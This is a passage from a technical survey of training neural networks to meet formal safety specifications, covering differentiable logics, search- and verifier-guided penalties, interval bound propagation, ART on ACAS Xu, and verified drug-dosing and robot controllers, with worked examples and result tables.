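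Capucci and colleagues consider this result of little use because the loss in practice is never exactly zero. Their claim about the loss is fair for an average over thousands of inputs, but too strong for a single output, where a hinge reaches zero as soon as the inequality holds. When an output's loss is small but positive, the theorem doesn't bound how far the output can be from the permitted set.

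Training also needs a usable gradient. A property called shadow-lifting requires the value of "A and B" to improve whenever either part improves. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, by Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), states this as the requirement that the slope with respect to each part be positive when all parts have the same non-zero value. Sums and products meet this condition, but minimum and maximum don't.

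Two other properties come from ordinary logic. Idempotence means that "A and A" has the same value as A, so writing a requirement twice doesn't change its weight. Associativity means that moving the brackets doesn't change the value. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no rule for "and" can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once.

A short calculation shows why. Write f(a, b) for the value of "A and B". Idempotence and associativity together give

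f(a, f(a, b)) = f(f(a, a), b) = f(a, b).

Let s be the slope of f with respect to b at the point b = a. Differentiating both ends of the equation there gives s² = s, so if s is positive it must be 1. By the same reasoning, the slope with respect to a must be 1. But f(a, a) = a means that the two slopes add up to 1, so they cannot both be 1.

A rule can have any two of the properties. DL2's sum is associative and shadow-lifting but not idempotent, because it counts a repeated requirement twice. The maximum is associative and idempotent but not shadow-lifting, and a plain average is idempotent and shadow-lifting but not associative. In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues leave out idempotence and report that no rule can be both associative and shadow-lifting, but DL2's sum is a counterexample.

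Affeldt and colleagues used Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to compare seven logics. They examined each logic's algebraic properties, whether it has shadow-lifting, and whether it has a sound system of proof rules. No logic had every property they examined, but product logic and DL2 came closest to combining the three kinds. The researchers also found errors in earlier proofs written by hand, including their own. They had assumed that their fuzzy comparisons always stayed between 0 and 1, and the formal proof showed that this was false.

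### Quantitative linear logic

Quantitative linear logic (QLL) gives up idempotence and replaces minimum and maximum with smooth approximations. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, use these rules for training:

loss(a ≤ b) = a − b,

loss(A and B) = (1/p) · log(e^(pA) + e^(pB)),

loss(A or B) = −(1/p) · log(e^(−pA) + e^(−pB)).

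A and B on the right stand for the two losses. As the hardness p grows, the rules approach the maximum and the minimum. The loss for a single inequality has no cut-off at zero, so it becomes negative when the inequality holds and keeps falling as the output moves further into the permitted set.

With the invented scores for property 2 and p = 1, the loss is 0.21. The gradient for clear of conflict is 1, and the gradients for the four alternatives add up to −1. Weak left gets 75% of that total, weak right 17%, strong right 6% and strong left 2%. At p = 5, the loss is almost exactly 0.5 and weak left gets more than 99.9%. Every alternative gets some gradient, and the total stays the same however small the violations are. The product in DL2 has only the first of these advantages.

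The smooth rules are not sound in the ordinary sense, because the loss can be negative even when the output breaks the property. If "clear of conflict" exceeds each of the other four scores by 0.1, the output breaks property 2, but at p = 5 the loss is −0.18. Flinkow and colleagues prove that a loss of zero or less is equivalent to meeting the condition only for infinite p, where the rules are exactly maximum and minimum. For finite p, an engineer can lower the threshold to correct for this. The smooth minimum of four numbers is at most (log 4)/p below the true minimum, so at p = 5 a loss below −0.28 guarantees that property 2 holds.

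Capucci and colleagues provide the theory behind these rules. Linear logic treats a statement as a resource that a proof can't copy freely, which suits a calculus where two copies of a violation count for more than one copy. In their version, proofs also have numerical values. Their main result for training is that e^(−loss) equals the degree to which the formula holds. A loss of 0 corresponds to a degree of 1, the threshold of truth, and a loss of 0.5 to a degree of 0.61. Every value of the loss therefore has a logical meaning, whereas DL2's theorem covers only a loss of 0.

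This degree follows the smooth rules, so the output with a loss of −0.18 has a degree of 1.19 even though it breaks property 2. The theorem also leaves out "for all", so it applies to a single output and not to a whole input region. The paper contains no experiments.

### Experiments with different logics

In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained a network on German traffic signs with the condition that the probabilities for each group of related signs, such as danger signs, add up to at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. This had to hold for all changes to the image of up to ε = 16/255. After ordinary training, a search found no violations for 63.6% of test images. The share was 88.6% with DL2 and between 92.8% and 94.2% with four fuzzy logics. Accuracy fell by less than one point in every case.

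Here, using a logic mattered far more than which logic was used, and the ranking of the logics contradicts the theory. Gödel logic, which lacks shadow-lifting, did better than DL2, which has it. Łukasiewicz logic did best, although its loss is zero for some violations of this condition. For example, if a group has a total probability of 0.9, the two inequalities have truth values of about 0.04 and 0.96, which add up to just over 1, so the loss is zero.

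How a single inequality was measured made a larger difference. On handwritten digits, the condition was that no output change by more than 0.1 within ε = 0.4. This condition contains no "and" or "or", so the logics differ only in their rule for comparisons. The share that withstood the search was 80.8% with DL2's hinge and 93.5% with the fuzzy comparison. On pictures of clothing, with ε = 0.2, the shares were 58.1% and 86.9%, though the fuzzy version lost four more points of accuracy.

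A rule of the form "if A then B" also carries a risk, because it is true whenever A is false. Flinkow and colleagues trained digit classifiers with two such rules, one for even digits and one for odd, and expected each "if" part to be false about half the time. With four of the logics, the odd-digit rule's "if" part was always false, so the networks satisfied that rule without learning anything from its "then" part.

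The high scores under search may be misleading, because the search tries to maximise the loss of the logic being tested, and a loss with poor gradients can make the search fail. In 2026 experiments, Flinkow and colleagues trained digit classifiers to give the correct class the highest score within ε = 0.2 of each image. With Gödel logic, 94.7% of images withstood a search that used the Gödel loss, but only 0.3% withstood one that used the QLL loss. A verifier could not prove the condition for any image.

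The same experiments compare the logics by the share of images for which a verifier proved the condition. The networks are very small, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels, and the regions are small boxes around images. The figures are averages over five random seeds. STL in the table is a rule by Varnai and Dimarogonas for Signal Temporal Logic, a language for requirements on signals over time. It also approximates the maximum and minimum smoothly, but it is not associative.

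| Condition | Ordinary training | DL2 | STL | QLL (p = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: correct class has the highest score, ε = 0.2 | 0% | 10.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Clothing: no confusion with footwear or the reverse, ε = 0.1 | 19.0% | 31.0% | 25.8% | 87.2% |
| Digits: score of the correct class above a fixed threshold, ε = 0.1 | 2.0% | 24.2% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Dice: exactly one of each pair of opposite faces, ε = 4/255 | 6.2% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 14.7% |

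QLL's lead is large for the clothing condition, though its accuracy is about two points lower. The other results are less certain. For the highest-score condition on digits, QLL's standard deviation across seeds is 23 points. The dice test set has only 68 images, and on it the four fuzzy logics reached between 2.9% and 5.9%, no better than ordinary training. STL ties with QLL on the threshold condition, although Flinkow and colleagues claim a substantial lead for QLL on every condition. Another test only forbids predicting two opposite faces together, and there STL reached 73.5% and QLL 69.7% at the same hardness setting.

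The tie is informative because the threshold condition is a single inequality. STL and QLL both use the plain difference a − b, while DL2 cuts it off at zero, and this is the only difference behind the 93.4% and 24.2% results. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that once the inequality holds at the current point, the hinge gives the search no direction, so it misses violations nearby. They admit that their experiments cannot fully separate this effect from the effect of the rules for "and" and "or".

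The hinge leaves the choice among permitted outputs to the task loss. Without the cut-off, a safety penalty would keep competing with the task loss long after the output is safe. Under property 3, for example, the plain difference would keep pushing the score for "clear of conflict" away from the boundary. An engineer could avoid this by using the plain difference to search for bad inputs and the hinge, with a margin, to update the weights.

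## Penalising violations found by search

Computing the largest violation in a region usually takes too long, so many researchers penalise the largest one that a gradient search can find during training. A verifier attempts a proof only after training. The search is fast and works on any network with usable gradients. It also raises no false alarms, because running the network on a counterexample confirms it. But the search can miss counterexamples, and then the penalty is too small.

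### Searching inside the box

The search is the projected gradient search used in adversarial training, except that it explores the specification's box instead of a small region around an example, and follows the gradient of the violation instead of the task loss. When an input leaves its interval, the search moves it back to the nearest limit. Each training step runs the search from one or more random points in the box, multiplies the largest violation found by λ, adds the result to the task loss and updates the weights.

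The object monitor from the first section is small enough to compare the search with the true answer. Its specification covers speeds v from 0 to 5 and angles θ from 0.5 to 2.5, and requires the score y1 for "report" to exceed the score y2 for "ignore". Where v is larger than θ,

y2 − y1 = 1.5v − 2.25θ.

This difference increases with speed and decreases with angle, so the worst input is (5, 0.5), where y2 exceeds y1 by 6.375. When v is smaller than θ, the difference is −0.5v − 0.25θ, which is never positive.

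Suppose the search starts at (2, 1), where the violation is 0.75, and each step raises speed by 1 and lowers the angle by 0.4. The first step reaches (3, 0.6), where the violation is 3.15. The second would reach (4, 0.2), but the search resets the angle to its limit of 0.5, and the violation at (4, 0.5) is 4.875. The third step reaches (5, 0.5). A search that stopped after one step would report less than half of the true maximum. Random sampling alone is weaker still, since only about one point in 480 has a violation above 6.

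A weak search can leave the network unsafe. Suppose training always penalises the point (4, 1), taking gradient steps of size 0.01 on the output weights as in the first section. After seven steps the violation there is gone, but at (5, 0.5) "ignore" is still ahead by 1.18. If the seven steps penalise (5, 0.5) instead, the whole region becomes safe, with "report" ahead by at least 0.3 everywhere.

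Whether the search finds a violation also depends on where it starts. In 30% of the box, v is smaller than θ, and the difference y2 − y1 rises towards lower speeds. A search that starts there ends at (0, 0.5), where "report" leads by 0.125, and finds no violation, although 55% of the box violates the specification. A search on the hinge fails from more starting points. The hinge has no gradient where the condition already holds, so a search that starts in the safe 45% of the box never moves.

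Restarts reduce the risk. With five random starts, the chance that all fail is 0.2% for the plain difference and 1.8% for the hinge. These chances are small only because the unsafe part is large. In a box with many inputs, a violation confined to one corner is much harder to find.

### The 2025 framework and its tests

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues built this loop into their 2025 framework for property-driven training. Each training example has its own box, given as a list of lower and upper limits. Fischer and colleagues had already mentioned boxes of any shape for DL2, but had tested only small cubes around examples. In the 2025 framework, the engineer writes the output condition separately from the choice of logic. Training uses the penalised objective from the first section, averaged over the examples, and searches each example's box for the worst violation. The search is a modified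 version of AutoPGD, because the plain search depends heavily on good settings to succeed.

In these experiments, the search takes 20 steps from each of 30 random starts for handwritten digits, and 50 steps from each of 80 random starts for a drone controller. If every start runs to the end, that is 600 and 4,000 gradient computations per example, respectively, in each of 100 passes through the data. All the experiments together still took less than 27 hours on rented processors because the networks are small.

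The digit test requires that no output change by more than 0.05 when each pixel changes by up to 0.3. The first version of the paper gives these results:

| Training | Accuracy | Condition holds at a random point | Condition withstands the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.30% | 85.64% | 0.49% |
| DL2 | 96.96% | 98.08% | 92.38% |
| Fuzzy logic | 87.48% | 99.28% | 93.04% |

Random testing is a poor check because the ordinary network looks mostly safe at random points, yet the search finds violations around more than 99% of the test images. DL2 removes nearly all of the violations that the search can find, but lowers accuracy by 2.3 points. These figures are slightly favourable because the researchers chose the best of the last ten passes by the product of the three columns, all measured on the test set.

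This condition is local robustness, so the digit test doesn't show whether the method works on larger regions. The drone test comes closer to showing this. The drone glides like the winged seed of the Javan cucumber and should follow a straight line down, y = −x. A network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons takes six inputs (two velocities, pitch angle, pitch rate and two coordinates) and sets the position of the drone's centre of mass between 0.181 and 0.193.

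| Situation | Output condition | Withstands search, ordinary training | Withstands search, DL2 | Error with DL2, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Far above the line | At least 0.187 (pitch down) | 34.38% | 98.44% | 1.8 times |
| 2. Close to the line, suitable pitch angle | Between 0.184 and 0.19 | 0% | 95.31% | 2.9 times |
| 3. Just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly | At most 0.187 (pitch up) | 0% | 95.31% | 3.4 times |
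| 4. Close to the line | Changes at most 0.3 times as much as the input | 0% | 71.88% | 5.1 times |

The error is the root mean square difference from the desired output. It rises from 3% to 5.5% of the controller's output range for property 1, and to 15% for property 4. A fuzzy logic did better than DL2 on property 4, where the search found no violation for 93.75% of test points, but its error was six times that of ordinary training. All the drone percentages are multiples of 1/64, so they probably come from only 64 test points, and 95.31% would be 61 of them.

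These regions are only partly global. Each one leaves several inputs free over their full range, so it is far larger than a small cube around an example. But its limits depend on a data point, and the percentages are calculated over data points. In the original specification, the drone is far above the line when y ≥ 2 − x, where x is the drone's horizontal position. The framework turns this slanted region into a box by using the data point's horizontal position for x in that limit.

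As the formulas stand, this changes the meaning of the property. For a data point at x = 20, the box contains every height above −18 at any horizontal position. It therefore includes a drone at x = 5 and y = −10, which is five metres below the line, and the penalty would train the network to pitch down there. Some of the extra error may come from such points. Property 3, as printed, has a simpler error. "Moving fast" requires a forward velocity of at most −0.3 m/s, but the permitted range for that velocity starts at 0.97. The intended input is probably the other velocity, which ranges from −0.61 to −0.04.

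The paper reports no verification of these networks, and it concedes that training with such a loss gives almost no guarantees.

### When a verifier checks the result

The main objection to search is that failing to find a violation doesn't prove the network is safe. The penalty is zero whether the search failed because the network is safe, because the search started in the wrong place, or because the loss gave it no direction to follow.

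Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2025), in the conference poster *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine Learning via Differentiable Logics*, show how much the results of search and verification can differ. They trained digit classifiers to keep their outputs roughly constant when the input changes by up to ε = 0.4. For the network trained with DL2, the search found no violations on any image. A verifier given 500 images proved the condition at the same ε for 73 of 356, or 20.51%. The other 144 images are missing from the total, apparently because the verifier reached no answer. If so, it found counterexamples for 283 images.

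The same network did much better on smaller regions. The verifier proved 55.29% of the decided cases at ε = 0.3 and 92.98% at ε = 0.2. After ordinary training, it proved less than 1% at ε = 0.2. Training on a larger region than the one to be verified can therefore give a useful safety margin.

The argument for search is that it takes little compute and can still produce a network that a verifier can prove safe. The experiments with quantitative linear logic support this. Flinkow and colleagues used a search during training, then ran the verifier Marabou with a limit of 30 seconds per query. The following table repeats some of the proof percentages from the previous section and adds the results for search. It also shows the percentages of undecided cases and counterexamples, which make up the remainder.

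| Condition | Logic | Withstands search | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing not confused with footwear, ε = 0.1 | DL2 | 99.8% | 31.0% | 32.4% | 36.6% |
| Clothing not confused with footwear, ε = 0.1 | QLL | 99.0% | 87.2% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Digit score above a threshold, ε = 0.1 | DL2 | 100% | 24.2% | 46.6% | 29.2% |
| Digit score above a threshold, ε = 0.1 | QLL | 100% | 93.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
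| Correct digit has the highest score, ε = 0.2 | DL2 | 70.4% | 10.4% | 63.2% | 26.4% |
| Correct digit has the highest score, ε = 0.2 | QLL | 67.7% | 46.0% | 24.0% | 30.0% |

For the first two conditions, the two logics score almost the same under search. But the verifier found counterexamples for a third to a half of the images with DL2 and for hardly any with QLL, where most of the unproved cases were undecided. Search during training therefore doesn't have to produce a network that only appears safe. All these regions are small cubes around images, however, so the table gives little evidence about boxes like those of ACAS Xu.

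An earlier logic from the same group also avoids the hinge's zero gradient. It uses softplus, a smooth curve that falls towards zero but never reaches it:

loss(a ≤ b) = log(1 + e^(a − b)).

For a single inequality, a search that uses only the direction of the gradient takes the same path with softplus as with the plain difference a − b. The two losses produce different weight updates during training, because the softplus gradient shrinks as the output moves further into the permitted set.

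Another poster, *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2025), tested softplus on photographs of dice. The network had to avoid predicting two opposite faces together when pixels changed by up to 16/255. Among the images on which Marabou reached an answer, it proved this for all 66 after training with softplus and for none of 49 after training with DL2. Accuracy was 91.3% with softplus, DL2 and ordinary training.

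Flinkow and Monahan's slides in *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) report that the same condition was proved for 91.2% of images at the same radius, but accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 85.8% from ordinary training. The absence of any accuracy loss on the poster may have been luck, since the test set has fewer than 70 images and neither source reports how much the results vary across random seeds.

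### Letting the verifier supply the counterexamples

A verifier can also be used during training. After a round of ordinary or penalised training, it tries to prove that the network meets the specification. If it succeeds, training stops. If it returns a counterexample, the next round adds that point to the training data and penalises the violation there. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on verified controllers, calls this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). It explains that randomly sampled training data are not enough because a specification must hold over the whole domain, whereas ordinary machine learning can tolerate some test errors.

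Suppose the verifier first returns (4, 1) for the object monitor. Seven gradient steps remove the violation there, but the next proof attempt fails and might return (5, 0.5), where the violation is 1.18. Two more steps on that point make the monitor output "report" throughout the region, so the third proof attempt succeeds and the loop ends.

Unlike gradient search, this loop can't get stuck at a point like (0, 0.5), because a complete verifier with enough time will find a counterexample if one exists. But a verifier usually looks for any counterexample, not the worst one. The one it returns may violate the specification only slightly, and training on it may do little to fix the worst inputs. Each round can also repair one point and break another, so old counterexamples need to stay in the training data. Even then, the loop may not end.

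Verification takes far longer than a few gradient steps, so it makes sense to run the gradient search at every weight update and the verifier only between rounds. The search removes the large, easily found violations, and the verifier looks for those that remain. Lin and colleagues compared this kind of training on counterexamples with their ART method, which trains on a proven bound.

### Violations as a cost in reinforcement learning

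In reinforcement learning, a controller learns from rewards for its own actions instead of from labelled examples. A simple safety cost lowers the reward after a bad event such as a collision, so the controller has to collide, at least in simulation, before it learns to avoid it. A specification can supply a cost earlier. Whenever the controller reaches a situation that the specification covers, the training program samples nearby inputs, runs the network on each and counts how many outputs break the condition. It then uses

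reward − λ · (share of sampled inputs with a violation)

in place of the reward. Since reinforcement learning doesn't need a gradient of the reward, a plain count is enough, and the engineer can do without a differentiable logic.

The share also measures something different from the worst violation. For the untrained object monitor, it is 55% over the whole region, and a sample of 100 points estimates this to within about five percentage points. The estimate becomes less useful as training succeeds. If only 0.1% of the region is still unsafe, 100 random points will miss it about nine times out of ten, making the penalty zero. The penalty discourages widespread violations well, but finding rare ones requires a search or a verifier.

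### A drug-dosing network with a proof for the whole treatment

A specification covers one decision of a network, but safety usually depends on a long series of decisions. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) prove a property of one decision and derive from it a limit that holds for an entire treatment. Their network was trained in the ordinary way, without a specification penalty, so the result is evidence for verifying a network after training, not for the penalty. They mention property-driven training only as a way to make such a network more likely to pass verification.

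The network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its blood concentration is too high and fails to cure the infection if it is too low. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Its inputs are the drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and its output is the dose for the next 12 hours. The training data came from 50 simulated patients whose doses followed a fixed rule.

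After a dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then declines. In the model that Sirman and colleagues use, the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. With c for the current concentration, C for the safe limit and K for the peak rise per unit of dose, the specification is

for all inputs in the box: c + K · dose ≤ C.

The box contains concentrations from 0 to C, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg. K depends on how quickly the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug and on the volume it spreads through. These quantities are constant for each patient, so the condition is linear in the network's input and output, and a standard verifier can handle it. As an invented example, if C is 40, c is 30 and each milligram raises the peak by 0.01, the dose must not exceed 1,000 mg.

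Sirman and colleagues checked this with Marabou through Vehicle, then used the proof assistant Rocq to extend it to any number of doses by induction. The proof requires the interval between doses to be at least as long as the time from a dose to its peak, so by the next dose all earlier doses have passed their peaks and their combined concentration can only fall. The new dose adds at most K · dose, so the specification keeps the total at or below C until the following dose, when the argument repeats. The proof has no time limit, whereas methods that compute the reachable states step by step accumulate approximation errors and can cover only a limited time.

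The exact condition was hard to verify because Marabou can't handle strict inequalities, and negating "at most" to search for a counterexample gives "more than". Sirman and colleagues therefore split the box at 99% of the safe limit. Below that level they verified a slightly stronger condition, and above it they required a dose so small that it counts as zero. They proved in Rocq that the two parts together imply the original specification.

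The guarantee still rests on several assumptions. Rocq accepts the verifier's result as an axiom without checking it, so a bug in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the proof. The model treats the body as a single compartment, and real patients may absorb the drug differently. The theorem's formula for the total concentration counts only the doses given during treatment and omits any drug already in the blood at the start, although that amount helps determine the first dose. The formula is therefore complete only for patients who start with none. The same induction would probably work for other patients, since the initial amount also declines, but the printed theorem doesn't state this.

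The proof also covers only overdoses. A network that gave almost no drug would pass, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats an infection.

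## Penalising a proven bound on the violation

Penalising a sound bound on the violation, instead of searching for counterexamples, removes the risk of missing one. If training brings this penalty to zero, the bound proves that the network meets the specification. But a loose bound also penalises safe networks.

### Interval bounds for the object monitor

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network's computation with a lower and an upper limit. To get the upper limit of a neuron's weighted sum, the method uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the lower limit. ReLU then replaces negative limits with zero.

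Lin and colleagues work through this for their object monitor, whose specification covers speeds v from 0 to 5 and angles θ from 0.5 to 2.5. The hidden value q1 = relu(v + 0.5θ) lies between 0.25 and 6.25. The difference v − θ lies between −2.5 and 4.5, so q2 = relu(v − θ) lies between 0 and 4.5. For the scores y1 = q1 − q2 ("report") and y2 = 0.5·q1 + q2 ("ignore"), this gives

y1 in [0.25 − 4.5, 6.25 − 0] = [−4.25, 6.25],

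y2 in [0.125 + 0, 3.125 + 4.5] = [0.125, 7.625].

The specification requires y1 > y2. The worst combination these intervals allow is y2 = 7.625 with y1 = −4.25, so the bound on y2 − y1 is 11.875. The true maximum is 6.375.

The bound is loose because intervals don't record that two values depend on the same neuron. The score y2 can reach 7.625 only if q1 is 6.25, and y1 can reach −4.25 only if q1 is 0.25. Simplifying the difference to −0.5·q1 + 2·q2 before inserting the limits removes this conflict and lowers the bound to 8.875. The rest of the gap comes from the inputs, because q1 = 0.25 requires a speed of 0, while q2 = 4.5 requires a speed of 5.

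Interval bounds get looser with depth. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, analyse layers that only rotate their inputs, so the true set of outputs never grows. At each layer, interval bound propagation encloses the rotated box in a new upright box, and the next layer rotates that larger box. With n neurons per layer, the intervals widen by a factor of about √(2n/π) per layer. After six layers of 50 neurons, the size of an ACAS Xu network, they would be about 5,700 times as wide as the smallest box around the true outputs. Real layers are not pure rotations, so this figure only indicates how fast the looseness can grow.

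### Why a bound of zero is a proof

Let B be the box of outputs that the method computes for the input region D, and let U be the largest violation by any output in B.

Every output f(x) with x in D lies in B, by induction over the layers. The inputs lie within their limits by definition. If all values in one layer lie within their limits, so do all values in the next, because the method computes the new limits from the most extreme combinations that the previous limits allow.

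Since f(x) lies in B for every x in D, its violation is at most U. A violation is never negative, so if U is zero, every violation is zero and the specification holds.

The second half of the argument works for any method whose computed set contains all the true outputs, and Lin and colleagues state their theorem in this general form. The object monitor requires a strict inequality, but a bound of zero proves only that y1 ≥ y2 unless the condition includes a margin.

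Rounding is another weak point, because floating-point arithmetic can put a computed bound slightly on the wrong side of the true one. Krukowski and colleagues use a C++ library that accounts for rounding errors. Most training programs don't account for them, so their proofs hold only if rounding errors are ignored.

### How a loose bound misdirects training

Gradient descent on the bound lowers the worst case that the intervals allow. This worst case may combine values that no single input produces. The table compares two gradients for the object monitor's output weights, one from the true worst input (5, 0.5) and one from the interval bound. Each entry gives the direction and relative size of the change to the weight.

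| Weight | Change from the true worst input | Change from the interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| q1 to "report" | +5.25 | +0.25 |
| q1 to "ignore" | −5.25 | −6.25 |
| q2 to "report" | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| q2 to "ignore" | −4.5 | −4.5 |

A training step based on the bound leaves the first weight almost unchanged, although raising it is one of the two most effective corrections. The bound uses q1 = 0.25 to compute the lowest score for "report", so this weight appears to have little effect. As a result, a step of size 0.01 based on the bound lowers the true worst violation by 0.75, while a step based on the true worst input lowers it by 0.96.

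The interval bound causes a more serious problem when the network is already safe. Seven gradient steps on (5, 0.5) made the network in the previous section safe, but its interval bound is still 6.65. A penalty based on this bound would keep changing the network even though it already meets the specification, possibly making it worse at its task.

Linear bound propagation, the method behind the tools DeepPoly and CROWN, is tighter because it expresses limits as linear formulas in the inputs. For the original object monitor, v − θ runs from −2.5 to 4.5, and over this range a straight line from 0 to 4.5 lies on or above the ReLU curve:

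q2 ≤ (9/14) · (v − θ + 2.5).

Substituting this into −0.5·q1 + 2·q2 gives

y2 − y1 ≤ 0.786v − 1.536θ + 3.214.

The right-hand side is largest at (5, 0.5), where it equals the true maximum, 6.375. The bound is exact here because the line touches the ReLU curve at the worst input. For the safe network, the same method gives a bound of 1.45, which is much better than 6.65 but still doesn't prove that the network meets the specification.

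### Splitting the input region

Bounds become tighter when the region is smaller. Lin and colleagues cut the monitor's region in half along both inputs, which gives four parts:

| Speed v | Angle θ | Interval bound on y2 − y1 | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 9.125 | 6.375 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 6.875 | 4.125 |
| 0 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 5.375 | 2.625 |
| 0 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 3.125 | 0.375 |

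Every input in the region lies in one of the four parts, so the largest of the four bounds, 9.125, is a sound bound for the whole region. No input in the region can therefore produce a violation as large as the earlier value of 11.875. If all four bounds were zero, the specification would hold throughout the region.

The gap between the bound and the true maximum is 5.5 for the whole region and 2.75 in each part. Halving both input ranges again lowers the worst bound to 7.75, a gap of 1.375, but requires 16 parts. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, each round of halving multiplies the number of parts by 32.

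It is therefore better to split only the parts that still lack a proof. For the safe network, linear bounds prove three of the four parts immediately. The remaining part, which covers slow objects at small angles, needs two more cuts, so six parts are enough to prove the whole specification.

### The ART algorithm

ART, short for abstraction refinement-guided training, alternates between changing the weights and splitting the region. It starts with the specification's input regions and repeats these steps:

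1. Compute a sound bound on the violation for every part and add the bounds together. Compute the task loss on the training data.
2. Stop if the sum of the bounds is zero and the task loss is below a chosen limit.
3. Otherwise, take a gradient step on the sum of the two losses.
4. Select the k parts with the largest bounds.
5. In each selected part, score every input by multiplying the gradient of the loss with respect to that input's interval by the width of the interval.
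6. Cut the part in half along the input with the highest score.

The score estimates how much a cut along that input would lower the bound. For the object monitor, adding the sizes of the gradients at an interval's two ends gives 17.5 for speed and 5.5 for angle, so speed is cut first. This is the right choice because it lowers the worst interval bound to 9.375, compared with 11.625 for cutting angle.

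The algorithm has no explicit penalty weight, but splitting changes the balance between the two losses. Splitting the monitor's region into four lowers the worst bound from 11.875 to 9.125 but raises the sum of the bounds from 11.875 to 24.5. Regions where the specification is hard to prove therefore count for more as training goes on. In Lin and colleagues' own run of the example, the penalty reached zero after 11 iterations, with the region split into 76 parts.

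### What ART achieved in 2020

Lin and colleagues tested ART on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 of which break at least one of the ten published properties. They used DeepPoly bounds, split up to 200 parts in each pass through the data and trained for up to 100 passes.

| Networks | Splitting | Provably safe after training | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | Yes | 100% | 96.10% | 90.38% |
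| 36 unsafe | No | 94.44% | 94.45% | 87.88% |
| 9 safe | Yes | 100% | 96.25% | 93.82% |
| 9 safe | No | 88.89% | 94.29% | 86.32% |

Most networks became provably safe even without splitting, so DeepPoly's bounds were fairly tight on these regions. With splitting, the remaining few also became provably safe, and mean accuracy rose by about two points. Splitting increased the average training time per network only from 58 to 69 seconds.

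Accuracy here means agreement with the original network. The original training data are not public, so Lin and colleagues drew 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points at random and labelled them with the original networks' advice. Some of these labels may be wrong for the unsafe networks, so the nine networks that already met their specifications better show how much accuracy the training loses. After training, they gave different advice on almost 4% of the test points. The original weights would agree with every label, so if training started from them, the loose bound probably caused the change.

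The result shows that the method can enforce these properties, but it is weaker evidence about aircraft safety, because the engineers had accepted the violations of property 2. Lin and colleagues also overstate property 2 in their introduction, where they describe it as a requirement to advise "clear of conflict".

They compared ART with training on individual points, using eight networks that together cover all ten properties. One version of pointwise training used 5,000 points sampled from the specifications' input regions, and the other used counterexamples from the verifier ReluVal. Both also used the original training points to preserve accuracy. In most cases, neither version enforced the properties, and some networks lost a lot of accuracy. The counterexample version stopped improving after 20 passes.

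This is good evidence that a collection of bad points can be a poor substitute for a bound over the region. It is weaker evidence about search-based training, because neither version searched for a new worst input at every weight update.

The second test used a network that predicts from six inputs whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Its 500 properties set safety margins around particular data points, so they are closer to local robustness than to the ACAS Xu properties. The original network met 328 of them with an accuracy of 99.87%. ART certified 481 with an accuracy of 96.83%. Without splitting, it certified 420 and accuracy fell to 86.3%. ART's network has a different architecture from the original, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. The penalty never reached zero in this test, but a positive bound does not prove a violation, so the network may still meet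 some or all of the remaining 19 properties.

### Keeping a robot inside a safe set

The induction that extended the vancomycin proof from one dose to a whole treatment also works for robots. If every state in a safe set leads to another state in that set, the robot never leaves it. Control engineers call such a set invariant, and a single-step specification can express invariance.

Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2023), in *Failing with Grace*, build a penalty from it for a rectangular robot in an H-shaped room. They first train the controller on 500 planned routes. Then they divide the safe positions and orientations into cells and use interval bounds to find, for each cell, a box that contains every possible next state. The penalty is

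sum over boxes of [ (volume of the box)^(1/3) − (volume of its part inside the safe cells)^(1/3) ]².

A term is zero exactly when the whole box fits inside the safe cells. If all terms are zero, the safe cells form an invariant set. Training alternates with splitting cells, as in ART, but this method can also merge cells that no longer need to be separate. For two of the three controllers, the first division used 6,990 and 5,536 cells, while a uniform grid would need at least 14,000.

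After 50 rounds, the boxes extended noticeably less far outside the safe set, but Vlantis and colleagues don't report that the excess reached zero. The square in the formula may be partly responsible. If one eighth of a box with sides of 0.2 lies outside the safe cells, its term is only 0.00008, so the penalty does little to reduce small violations.

The bound is still useful when it stays above zero, because the robot can leave the safe set by at most that much in one step. An engineer could add a safety margin of that size around the obstacles. But a robot that has left the safe set may move further out at the next step. Vlantis and colleagues leave bounds for longer paths to future work.

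### Splitting during training for stable controllers

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the closest successor to ART. It presents a method for training controllers to meet a stronger goal than staying inside a set: they provably bring a system to rest at a target state, such as a pendulum balanced upright.

They train a second network alongside the controller, a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state a value similar to energy. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. With x′ for the state after x, the specification is

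for all x in the box: if V(x) < ρ, then V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x) and x′ lies in the box.

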